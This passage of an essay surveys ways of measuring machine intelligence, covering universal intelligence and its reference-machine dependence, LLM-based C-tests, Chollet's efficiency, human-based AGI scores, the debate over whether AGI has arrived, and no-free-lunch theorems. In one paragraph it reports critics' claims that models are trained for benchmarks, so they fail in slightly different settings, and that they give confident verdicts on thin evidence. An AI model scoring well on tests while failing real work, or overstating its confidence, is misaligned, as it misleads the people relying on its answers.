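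The same three environments can be described in a language that has a short built-in command for chess and needs longer programs for the other two. In that language, chess takes 2 bits, the "up" game 5 and the alternating game 6. G's total falls to 0.034 and S's rises to 0.264, which reverses their ranking even though the agents and environments are the same.

In much of the theory of complexity, the choice of language hardly matters. One universal machine can simulate another using a translation program, so changing the machine changes complexities by at most the length of that program. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the usual practice is to prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. This works for prediction because, on an endless computable sequence of zeros and ones, changing the machine changes a universal predictor's number of mistakes by at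 most a constant. A few extra mistakes matter less and less as the sequence goes on.

The measure of intelligence has no such protection, for two reasons. First, complexity appears in it as an exponent, so a 100-bit translation program can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Second, an agent's beliefs affect what it learns. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it expected, but an agent that wrongly believes an action to be disastrous never tries it, and so never discovers its mistake.

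### What Leike and Hutter prove

Legg and Hutter had warned that a change of reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how far this can go. They work with universal priors, which are sets of weights that give every environment in a very broad class, including all the computable ones, more than zero and add up to no more than 1. Each universal prior defines its own intelligence measure, on which scores lie between 0 and 1, and its own version of AIXI. Choose any margin ε, however small. Then:

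- For any computable agent, there is a universal prior under which it scores within ε of the highest possible score.
- For any version of AIXI, there is a universal prior under which it scores no more than ε, although the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any universal prior, there is a version of AIXI, built on a different prior, that scores within ε of the lowest possible score.

The proof of the second result uses an environment that never rewards an agent that starts with AIXI's first action, whatever that is, and always gives full reward to an agent that starts with any other. The proof gives this environment 99% of the weight and spreads the remaining 1% over all environments in the usual way. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

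The first result uses what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. This prior puts great weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy, but permanently stops all reward if the agent deviates. Under such a prior, even AIXI follows the policy unless it already expects very little future reward. The policy can be any computable one, so there is a measure of intelligence on which an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

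Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. For any agent, they can construct an environment that leads it to the point where a rival first acts differently, and from then on always rewards the agent and never the rival. If two agents act differently at some point while reward is still available, either can be ranked higher by giving such an environment nearly all the weight. Many measures cover all environments, but how they rank two such agents depends on the choice of universal prior.

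This shows that reversals are always possible, but not how common they are between sensible measures. The second result requires an environment designed to punish one particular opening move, and a language in which that environment is almost the simplest to describe. Leike and Hutter call the machines used in their two main constructions unnatural.

### The search for a natural machine

These results matter much less if some reference machines are natural and all natural ones rank agents in much the same way. Legg and Hutter suggest using only simple reference machines, for example by limiting the number of internal states and symbols. They expect that switching from one simple machine to another will have little effect on how highly intelligent agents rank, but they don't prove it.

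The physicist Markus Müller tried to define a natural machine. He imagined a process in which universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translation programs more likely, and looked for a stable share of time that the process would spend on each machine in the long run. Other machines could simulate a machine with a large share using short programs. Leike and Hutter report that no stable distribution exists.

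Another proposal is to admit only machines that have short translation programs to and from a standard one. Leike and Hutter object that someone would still have to choose the standard machine. The test may also exclude elaborate dogmas more easily than simple ones. By Leike and Hutter's figures, running the standard machine on a dogmatic one takes only 7 extra bits if the agent is to keep following the favoured policy until its expected reward falls to 0.01. The reverse translation has to include a description of that policy, which is very short for a policy such as "do nothing".

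Symmetry conditions are more promising. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) suggests them as possible desirable properties of a reference machine, though it describes such properties as elusive. Suppose that every environment gets the same weight as a twin in which each reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*. An agent that does nothing acts the same way in both, so its average reward across the two is one half. It can no longer score near the top unless every agent scores about one half. But this condition does not determine how much weight chess should get relative to the alternating game, because a language with a built-in command for chess can also have one for the twin of chess.

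### Bennett's objection

The choice of reference machine determines how much weight the measure gives each environment. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, points out that success also depends on the machine that runs the agent. He writes *f*₁ for a program, *f*₂ for whatever interprets it and *f*₃ for the world in which it pursues its goals. Performance depends on all three together, *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), so the same program may do well with one interpreter and badly with another. A claim that the program is intelligent by itself is therefore subjective. Bennett calls this mistake "computational dualism" because it separates software from hardware much as Descartes separated mind from body.

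He is right about programs, but comparing whole systems avoids the problem. In Legg and Hutter's formula, π is a rule from histories to actions, so it already describes what a program and its interpreter do together. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) likewise scores an algorithm and its hardware together. It also replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a chosen weight.

Bennett's alternative treats the agent as part of its environment. He describes behaviour in a fixed vocabulary, such as everything that can be true or false of one computer. When several policies fit the examples, he recommends the "weakest", the one that rules out the least, and he argues that no other rule learns from fewer examples. He presents this as an objective upper limit on intelligence. But the limit applies within one vocabulary and assumes that all tasks one can state in it are equally likely.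 Bennett defends this assumption by arguing that any other would imply that the environment favours some goals over others. Yet a different vocabulary would produce a different set of tasks, so here too the choice of language affects how tasks are weighted.

### From the formula to a test

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. Test designers often use a substitute from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds a program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its running time. A 10-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps has a complexity of about 20 bits.

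José Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin's measure in the 1990s to build the C-test, in which people or machines continue series of letters. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between a sequence that runs backwards through the alphabet and one that runs forwards in steps of two, so the next letter is g. The C-test accepts a series only if no other rule of similar complexity continues it differently, which also makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter mainly criticised the C-test for testing only prediction, because success in the world requires action.

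Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, set out to design an "anytime" test for any biological or artificial system that exists now or in the future. An examiner can stop the test at any point, and the result becomes more accurate the longer it runs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, explain how it differs from Legg and Hutter's measure. It uses only environments chosen to tell agents apart, starting with very simple ones and adjusting their complexity and speed to the agent's performance. The score reflects how complex and fast the environments can become before the agent fails, whereas Legg and Hutter average over all environments.

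*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) describes the first trial, in which people and a program took a version of this test. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each situation. The people and the program did the same exercises, each through a suitable interface. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, the humans did not clearly win.

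These results could mean that people and a simple learning algorithm have similar amounts of universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter had thought possible, or that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude. The possible reasons they list include that it did not adapt to the agent, used a narrow range of environments with simple patterns and no noise, and left out social behaviour. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also thought the results raised questions about using a universal distribution of environments at all.

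Rejecting the result is reasonable, just as it would be reasonable to distrust a new thermometer that showed ice and steam at the same temperature. But in rejecting it, the researchers judged the measure by an earlier belief that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, and that belief must come from other tasks, mostly human ones. The excuse about simple patterns also fits poorly with the original formula, which deliberately gives simple environments the most weight.

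### A language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo (2026) has since revived the C-test in *Artificiality's First Exam*, using a large language model as the reference machine. Descriptions in ordinary English now serve as the programs. A test item might list Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, and the description "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" would generate the rest. A description's length in bits depends on how improbable its words are under the language model, given the start of the list. Difficulty is this length plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes to work out the answer.

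He gave the items to twelve language models. With Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, as the reference machine, 51 items passed all his checks. The correlation between an item's difficulty rank and its success rank was −0.79, so the measure predicts quite well which items models fail. The models' abilities also correlated at 0.76 with their scores on an index that the research group Epoch compiles from many benchmarks, although the index includes only ten of the twelve.

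Hernández-Orallo repeated the exercise with two other reference machines, which gives some evidence of how much the choice of machine matters. The table covers five of the twelve models. For each, it shows the difficulty, in bits, at which a curve fitted to the model's results falls to two-thirds correct.

| Model tested | Qwen3-8B as reference | Qwen3-14B as reference | Phi-4 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
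| GPT-5.6 Sol | 194 | 129 | 125 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 176 | 119 | 128 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 167 | 116 | 130 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88 | 69 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89 | 59 | 71 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first with both Qwen machines but third with Phi-4. Claude Haiku 4.5 is ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Qwen3-14B but behind it with Phi-4. These reversals are small and may be noise, because each reference machine approved a different set, and the sets contained only 32, 51 and 38 items. But the first three models are far ahead of the last two with every machine.

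This is roughly what Legg and Hutter hoped for from natural machines, that switching between them would change the order only when scores were close. But these three reference machines all learned from human writing, and two belong to the same family. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that his test is biased towards English and Western culture, and says that other reference machines could represent other cultures. A list of Mediterranean countries is simple for a machine trained on an atlas, but for a creature that navigates by smell it would be almost like a random string. A test built on that creature's descriptions might produce a very different ranking.

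### Chollet's stated scope

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring new skills over a stated scope of tasks. Anyone who uses this definition must therefore specify the tasks, and Chollet does not claim that it covers all environments.

Skill by itself earns no credit, because a designer can build in the knowledge that a task requires, and a learner can make up for poor reasoning with enormous amounts of practice. Chollet therefore compares how far a system has to generalise beyond what it has met with the information it started with and the information it gained from experience. For a single task, leaving out some detail, the idea is

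efficiency = difficulty of generalisation ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

The full definition averages this over the tasks in the scope, weighting each by its value. Suppose two agents reach the same standard at equally difficult tasks, and both start with 1 unit of relevant knowledge. If one needs 2 units of experience and the other 11, their denominators are 3 and 12, so the first is four times as efficient. Deep Blue would rank low by this criterion even if the scope were only chess, because its programmers supplied most of the knowledge it used.

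Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards fast learning, because an agent that learns slowly earns less reward while it learns. But it does not penalise built-in knowledge, so in theory a vast table of ready-made answers could earn a high score. An agent that learns quickly without built-in knowledge could therefore rank above a well-prepared agent by Chollet's criterion but below it by Legg and Hutter's, even on the same tasks.

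Chollet also published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Several successors followed, including the game-like ARC-AGI-3. Hernández-Orallo objects that these tests don't use Chollet's mathematics, because people designed most of the items by hand and calibrated their difficulty against human performance. The objection is fair if the aim is a measure independent of humans. But Chollet deliberately chose a scope close to human abilities, because he thought comparing systems was meaningful only if they shared a scope of tasks and had similar prior knowledge.

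A stated scope makes disagreements easier to find, but the definition supplies no reason to choose one scope over another.

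## The view that human tasks are the right standard

Many AI researchers go further than Chollet and treat human tasks as the right standard, at least for machines. On this view, we should compare machines in the environments that matter to people, without having to consider every environment a computer could simulate. For example, someone choosing between two warehouse robots wants to know how well they work in warehouses, regardless of how they would do elsewhere.

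One reason for this view is that humans are the agreed example of general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls them the only existing one. If people did badly on a test of general intelligence, most researchers would blame the test, much as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo did when people failed to clearly beat a simple learning algorithm.

The other reason is that people will mostly use machines for human work. But the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* includes a warning that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did, so a machine's human-level abilities may be a poor guide to its usefulness. A dishwasher, for example, is useful even though it would fail a test of washing dishes by hand.

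Most versions of the view are definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can work in almost any part of an operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined the term again independently in 2001. He later helped devise the universal measure and co-wrote the 2026 paper, which bases its tests on human abilities.

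### Learning or doing, and which tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must be able to do the tasks straight away or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. The definitions may cover all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or all important tasks humans can do.

The main human-based standards are the "employment test" that Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, the Levels of AGI that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, and the AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which includes useful tasks that humans cannot do.

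| Definition | Do or learn | Which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Do | Anything computable |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Learn | Anything important |
| Chollet's efficiency | Learn | A stated scope, so far close to human abilities |
| Levels of AGI | Do | Non-physical things humans can do |
| AGI Score | Do | Cognitive things humans can do |
| Employment test | Do | Jobs that people get paid for |
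| OpenAI's definition | Do | Economically valuable work |

Goldfeder and colleagues prefer definitions based on learning because they have an obvious measure, how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. They argue that definitions based on what a system can do need an ever-growing list of benchmarks. But a tester can only measure speed of learning on particular tasks, and an agent may learn languages quickly and juggling slowly. So a definition based on learning also needs a list of tasks and a way to weight them.

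### Jobs and levels

Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation, with the employment test. As quoted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, this test requires programs to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and it measures progress by the fraction of those jobs they can do. Nilsson hoped for general-purpose systems that people could teach any of thousands of jobs, so his aim involved learning, even though his test checks what a system can already do.

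The fraction of jobs a machine can do depends on how one counts them. Suppose an economy has 70 warehouse workers on £25,000 a year, 20 clerks on £40,000 and 10 surgeons on £150,000. Machine X can do the warehouse job, and machine Y can do the other two. If each occupation counts equally, Y leads by two to one. If each worker counts equally, X leads by 70% to 30%. If each pound of wages counts equally, Y leads by 57% to 43%.

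No individual would pass the employment test, because nobody can do every job. The test therefore compares a machine with a whole workforce. It also leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children.

The Levels of AGI rate a machine on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with individual people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid of these two measures, in which a "general" system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone.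 AI systems of around 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent.

The "most tasks" rule can rank systems differently than an average would. Suppose one system is at the 99th percentile on four of ten tasks and the 40th on the other six, for an average of 63.6. Another is at the 55th percentile on all ten. The first has the higher average, but only the second is Competent.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that a system in this scheme is either narrow or general, with nothing in between. They propose five degrees of generality instead, which would separate a system that can do half of all human tasks from one that can do only a handful.

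### Ten domains at 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many different mental tests correlate. The list has ten domains, each worth 10%, and a system needs full marks in all of them to count as AGI. They score two OpenAI models this way, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

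| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

An employer who mainly needs office work done might instead give 20% each to knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, and split the remaining 20% equally among the other six domains. GPT-5 then gets 0.2 × (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.7) = 0.72 from the first four. It averages 0.35 on the rest, which adds 0.07, for a total of 79%. Someone who needs an assistant that remembers last week's conversations might give 20% to each of the three memory domains and split the other 40% among the remaining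 seven.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27% | 57% |
| Office work | 39% | 79% |
| Memory | 24% | 44% |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain and higher in some, so it ranks ahead under any positive weights. It also falls short of AGI under any positive weights, because a total of 100% requires full marks in every domain. The weights affect only totals between 0% and 100%, so the claim that "GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI" depends on the choice of equal weights.

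Some of the weights within the equally weighted domains are also odd. Planning, which the paper illustrates with a trip to three cities, counts for 1% of the total, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage would earn 9 points for its speed, and asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this problem. They say that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, that other weights could be reasonable, and that testers should report the whole profile. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. That comparison fits badly with adding up scores, which lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another.

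### A profile instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, which lists ten human abilities, or faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. People and machines would take the same private tests under the same conditions. The results would form a profile showing what percentage of the human sample the system outperforms on each faculty, with no total score.

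A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness, and one above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each one. A high score on one faculty can't make up for a low score on another, so the framework doesn't need weights between faculties. Testers still need to weight the tasks within each faculty, because they have to combine several tasks into one score for, say, memory.

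The two lists of ten differ a good deal, although both come from research on human cognition. Three of the ten domains in the AGI Score concern memory. Burnell and colleagues list one faculty for memory and another for learning, and they include separate faculties for attention, metacognition and social cognition. They measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Without speed, and with the other nine domains weighted equally, GPT-5's AGI Score would rise from 57% to 60%, while GPT-4's would stay at 27%.

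Burnell and colleagues present their list as a hypothesis about which abilities a system needs to be capable and general. They expect a system weak in any one of these abilities to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but they say researchers still have to show this. They also criticise earlier schemes, including the AGI Score, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. The criticism is fair, since a 100% AGI Score represents someone who has mastered every domain, which many well-educated adults have not done.

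### The argument that general intelligence is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, that large language models already have general intelligence. They use a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they grant that any exact threshold is arbitrary but think clear cases are easy to recognise. For example, they say that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.

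Much of Chen and colleagues' argument is that machines and people should be compared fairly. No person is perfect or has mastered every subject, so a machine should not have to meet either standard. Nor should it have to think as humans do or surpass them. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour and conversation, without looking inside anyone's head, and Chen and colleagues think people should judge machines the same way.

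Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
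- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues say that leading models have reached the first two tiers. They do not require machines to reach the third, because few humans do. They conclude that it would be unfair to reject this evidence of general intelligence from a model if people accept weaker evidence from one another.

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, had made a similar claim. It compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose.

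Yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 an AGI Score of only 57%, also by a human standard. The two assessments differ partly because Chen and colleagues look for impressive achievements in many fields, while the AGI Score requires every basic ability, including storing new memories. In the comments on Daily Nous, David Duffy compares the gaps in language models to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and says people with such deficits can still be generally intelligent. If he is right, a model that stores no new memories could be generally intelligent without the full range of abilities of a well-educated adult. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the *Nature* article, similarly calls human-level intelligence a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the article's question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

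### Is behaviour enough?

Several critics object to inferring intelligence from behaviour at all. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces this inference to functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of the role it plays. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines an enormous look-up table with a stored answer to everything anyone could type. Its answers would be fine, but nobody would call the table intelligent.

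Chen and colleagues would call it unfair to demand more than behaviour from machines when we do not demand it from people. Maudlin replies that demanding more just means using all the evidence. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully after learning that somebody has been making convincing fakes. Similarly, when a person answers a question without a phone, we know something about where the answer came from.

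Maudlin's table shows that intelligence cannot consist of good answers alone, but not that language models resemble the table, which would have to be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin thinks the models are also unintelligent systems with good outputs, but that claim needs separate evidence about how they work. His objection also matters less if the question is only how well an agent does at a task, because the table succeeds by that criterion.

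Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that humans and language models are not comparable black boxes. Engineers built the models to predict tokens, and Vannacci thinks this known mechanism explains the models' behaviour without appeal to intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain. This condition is strange, because people would still be intelligent even if neuroscientists explained all human behaviour by the workings of the brain.

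Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a more empirical case in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their letter to *Nature*. They argue that developers increasingly train models for the tests, so models can score highly and still fail in real settings that differ slightly from the tests. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts.

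Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a sign that similar outputs can come from very different processes. But overconfidence is a behaviour, and a test that penalised it would have distinguished the people from the models. The experiment is therefore a better reason to test more kinds of behaviour than to give up on behavioural tests.

They also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI, which they describe as robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments. But Gubrud's 1997 definition already referred to the human brain and to work that would otherwise need human intelligence, so the history is less clear than they suggest.

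### What the comparison leaves out

Chen and colleagues admit that language models do not form goals of their own. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when someone asked it a question. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds this reasoning much too hasty. He thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires an agent to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, and he points out that the comparison with the oracle is not an argument against this.

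They call it anthropocentric to object that language models have no bodies, and they point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story notes that their definition is also anthropocentric, because it refers to the tasks that humans can do. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, they cannot exclude it just by calling the objection anthropocentric. They could say that it is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, but then they should say what the exceptions are. Hendrycks and colleagues do so by explicitly excluding motor skills, because they want to test the mind and not the equipment attached to it.

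Fair comparison can also work against machines. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) points out that machines have far more data, memory and energy than any person, and suggests comparing a machine with a human who uses the same energy and space. Chen and colleagues treat efficiency as separate from intelligence, and say that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. Both positions are reasonable, but Chen and colleagues consider only the level an agent reaches, while the commenter also considers what it took to get there.

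The criterion can be unclear even for a single human task. The law professor Brian Leiter says on Leiter Reports that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges' written opinions often leave out their real reasons, such as political preferences or views on social policy, so a model that has read only the opinions never learns them. This is a serious weakness if the task is to predict what courts will do, but the students and the models may do better than the judges if the task is to apply the law as written.

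### The charge of anthropocentrism

A standard based on human tasks leaves out most of what humans cannot do. Bats find their way by echo, and an octopus can control eight arms independently. Burnell and colleagues note that some AI systems can already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They say that later versions of their list will have to deal with abilities that humans lack.

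Goldfeder and colleagues think humans are specialised, so they conclude that definitions of AGI based on human abilities contradict themselves by calling specialised abilities general. They argue that this is more than a quarrel about a word, because a field that sets out to copy humans may overlook more useful things that AI could do. That is a good reason not to make human abilities the only goal of research. It is a weaker objection to measuring AI against them, which can be done without the word "general". Their own standard, which covers anything important, also depends on human interests, because people decide what is important.

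*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Attard-Frost's definition of intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance". Attard-Frost holds that intelligence depends on agents, their environments and the people who measure them. If so, replacing human tasks with another list would still require someone to choose the environments and criteria.

A chosen standard can still be useful if its users state what they chose. Builders size doorways for people, which is sensible in a house even though it wouldn't suit every animal. Similarly, "above the median of adults with a secondary education on these ten faculties" is a clear claim that others can check, and it implies nothing about other animals, such as bats. When testers publish the separate scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own, although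 they can't include an ability that nobody tested.

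## Whether any method of reasoning succeeds everywhere

If one method of reasoning did best at every task, nobody would have to choose between lists of tasks. In the 1990s, the computer scientist David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorems, which seem to rule out such a method. They imply that every method of learning from data does only as well as guessing, on average over all possible problems.

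Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Someone eats a bowl of oatmeal every morning and uses earlier days to predict whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). Over three days there are eight possible histories. A method specifies a guess for each of the seven possible records of earlier days (none, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN), so there are 2⁷ = 128 methods.

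The table shows how many correct guesses three of them make. "Repeat" guesses T on the first day and then guesses that each bowl will match the one before. "Switch" also starts with T, but then guesses the opposite of the previous day's bowl. "Always T" guesses T every day, whatever the record.

| History | Repeat | Switch | Always T |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| TTN | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TNT | 1 | 3 | 2 |
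| TNN | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| NNT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NNN | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** | **12** |

Each of the three methods gets all three guesses right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three histories, and none right in one. The same is true of the other 125 methods. Whatever the record so far, the next bowl is tasty in half of the histories that continue it, so either guess is right in half of them.

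These totals give every history the same weight, but other weights can break the tie. Suppose the first bowl is a toss-up and each later bowl is like the one before four times out of five. Repeat then averages 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.1 correct guesses, and Switch averages 0.9. If the oatmeal instead changes from one bowl to the next four times out of five, Switch averages 2.1 and Repeat averages 0.9.

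A different criterion can also break the tie. Always T does better than Repeat in three histories and worse in two, so it comes out ahead if the criterion is the number of histories won. Their totals are equal only because one of Repeat's two wins, in NNN, is by two guesses.

### From oatmeal to learning and search

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two programs that learn to label things from examples, there are "as many" possible true labellings that favour the first as favour the second. He counted only errors on cases outside the training data, since any program can memorise the cases it has seen.

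One surprising consequence is that cross-validation and anti-cross-validation do equally well on unseen cases, averaged over all possible labellings. Researchers often use cross-validation to choose between several algorithms. They hold back some of the data and pick the algorithm that does best on it. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that does worst.

Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) extended the idea to search, such as looking for the highest point in a landscape by measuring one spot after another. If only measurements at new spots count, a program that climbs hills finds high ground no sooner, on average across all possible landscapes, than one that walks downhill or picks spots at random. In most of these landscapes, the height of one spot doesn't help predict the height of the next.

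According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all search methods tie on a set of equally likely landscapes if and only if every way of shuffling a landscape's heights among its spots produces another landscape in the set. Shuffling the heights of the Alps would put summits next to valley floors, so a set of realistic mountain ranges fails this condition. Igel and Toussaint think that most problems of practical interest fail it too.

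### Is the average a fair one?

Giving all eight oatmeal histories the same weight amounts to tossing a fair coin for each bowl. In such a world, nobody can learn anything about the future from the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the theorems have little significance if they only show that all learners are equal in a world where learning is impossible.

Wolpert had an answer to this in 1996. If the true weights are unequal, they could favour one algorithm as easily as another, so anyone who prefers an algorithm has to show that the weights favour it. He also proved that the algorithms tie again when one averages over all possible sets of weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average raises the same question again, because Wolpert needs a reason to treat all sets of weights alike. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of an objective chance that the world will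 present one learning problem instead of another.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says he never recommended equal weights as a description of the world, and treats them as a tool for proving other results. He adds that knowing the weights are unequal does not tell anyone which method to use. The oatmeal example supports this point. Kitchens where the oatmeal usually stays the same and kitchens where it usually changes both depart from equal weights, but they favour opposite methods. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that Repeat and Switch do equally well in real kitchens, but anyone who prefers Repeat is relying on a fact about kitchens.

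Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept a weaker theorem that does not rely on the average. For any method that draws conclusions from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another method does well. For example, Repeat gets every guess wrong in the history NTN, while a method that starts with N and then expects a change each time gets them all right.

This rules out a method that always succeeds when success is possible, but it doesn't rule out ranking some methods above others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results that Gordon Belot collected about predicting endless sequences of two outcomes. For every computable method, there is another that performs well wherever the first does and in some further situations too. By that criterion, some methods dominate others even though none is best, just as some numbers are larger than others even though none is largest. Belot's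 second type of result is that for every method, there is also another that performs well only where the first does not.

They then argue that many standard algorithms need a model as well as data. The user supplies this model, which is the set of hypotheses the algorithm may choose from. Learning theory can show that an algorithm does about as well as its model allows, which is a reason to prefer cross-validation to anti-cross-validation whatever the candidates are. But as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) points out, no model has a justification that holds in every situation.

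### Simple patterns in real data

If real problems have enough in common, one set of assumptions might suit most of them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that a learner guided by Occam's razor need only assume that the world has some structure, without specifying which. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues looked for evidence of this in real data and in neural networks trained on it.

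Goldblum and colleagues first tested whether the labels in real data sets look like random draws. The chance of shortening a random string by 20 bits or more is at most 2⁻¹⁹, or about one in half a million. They used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables on various subjects, often to far below their original length. They could therefore reject, with great confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were drawn uniformly at random.

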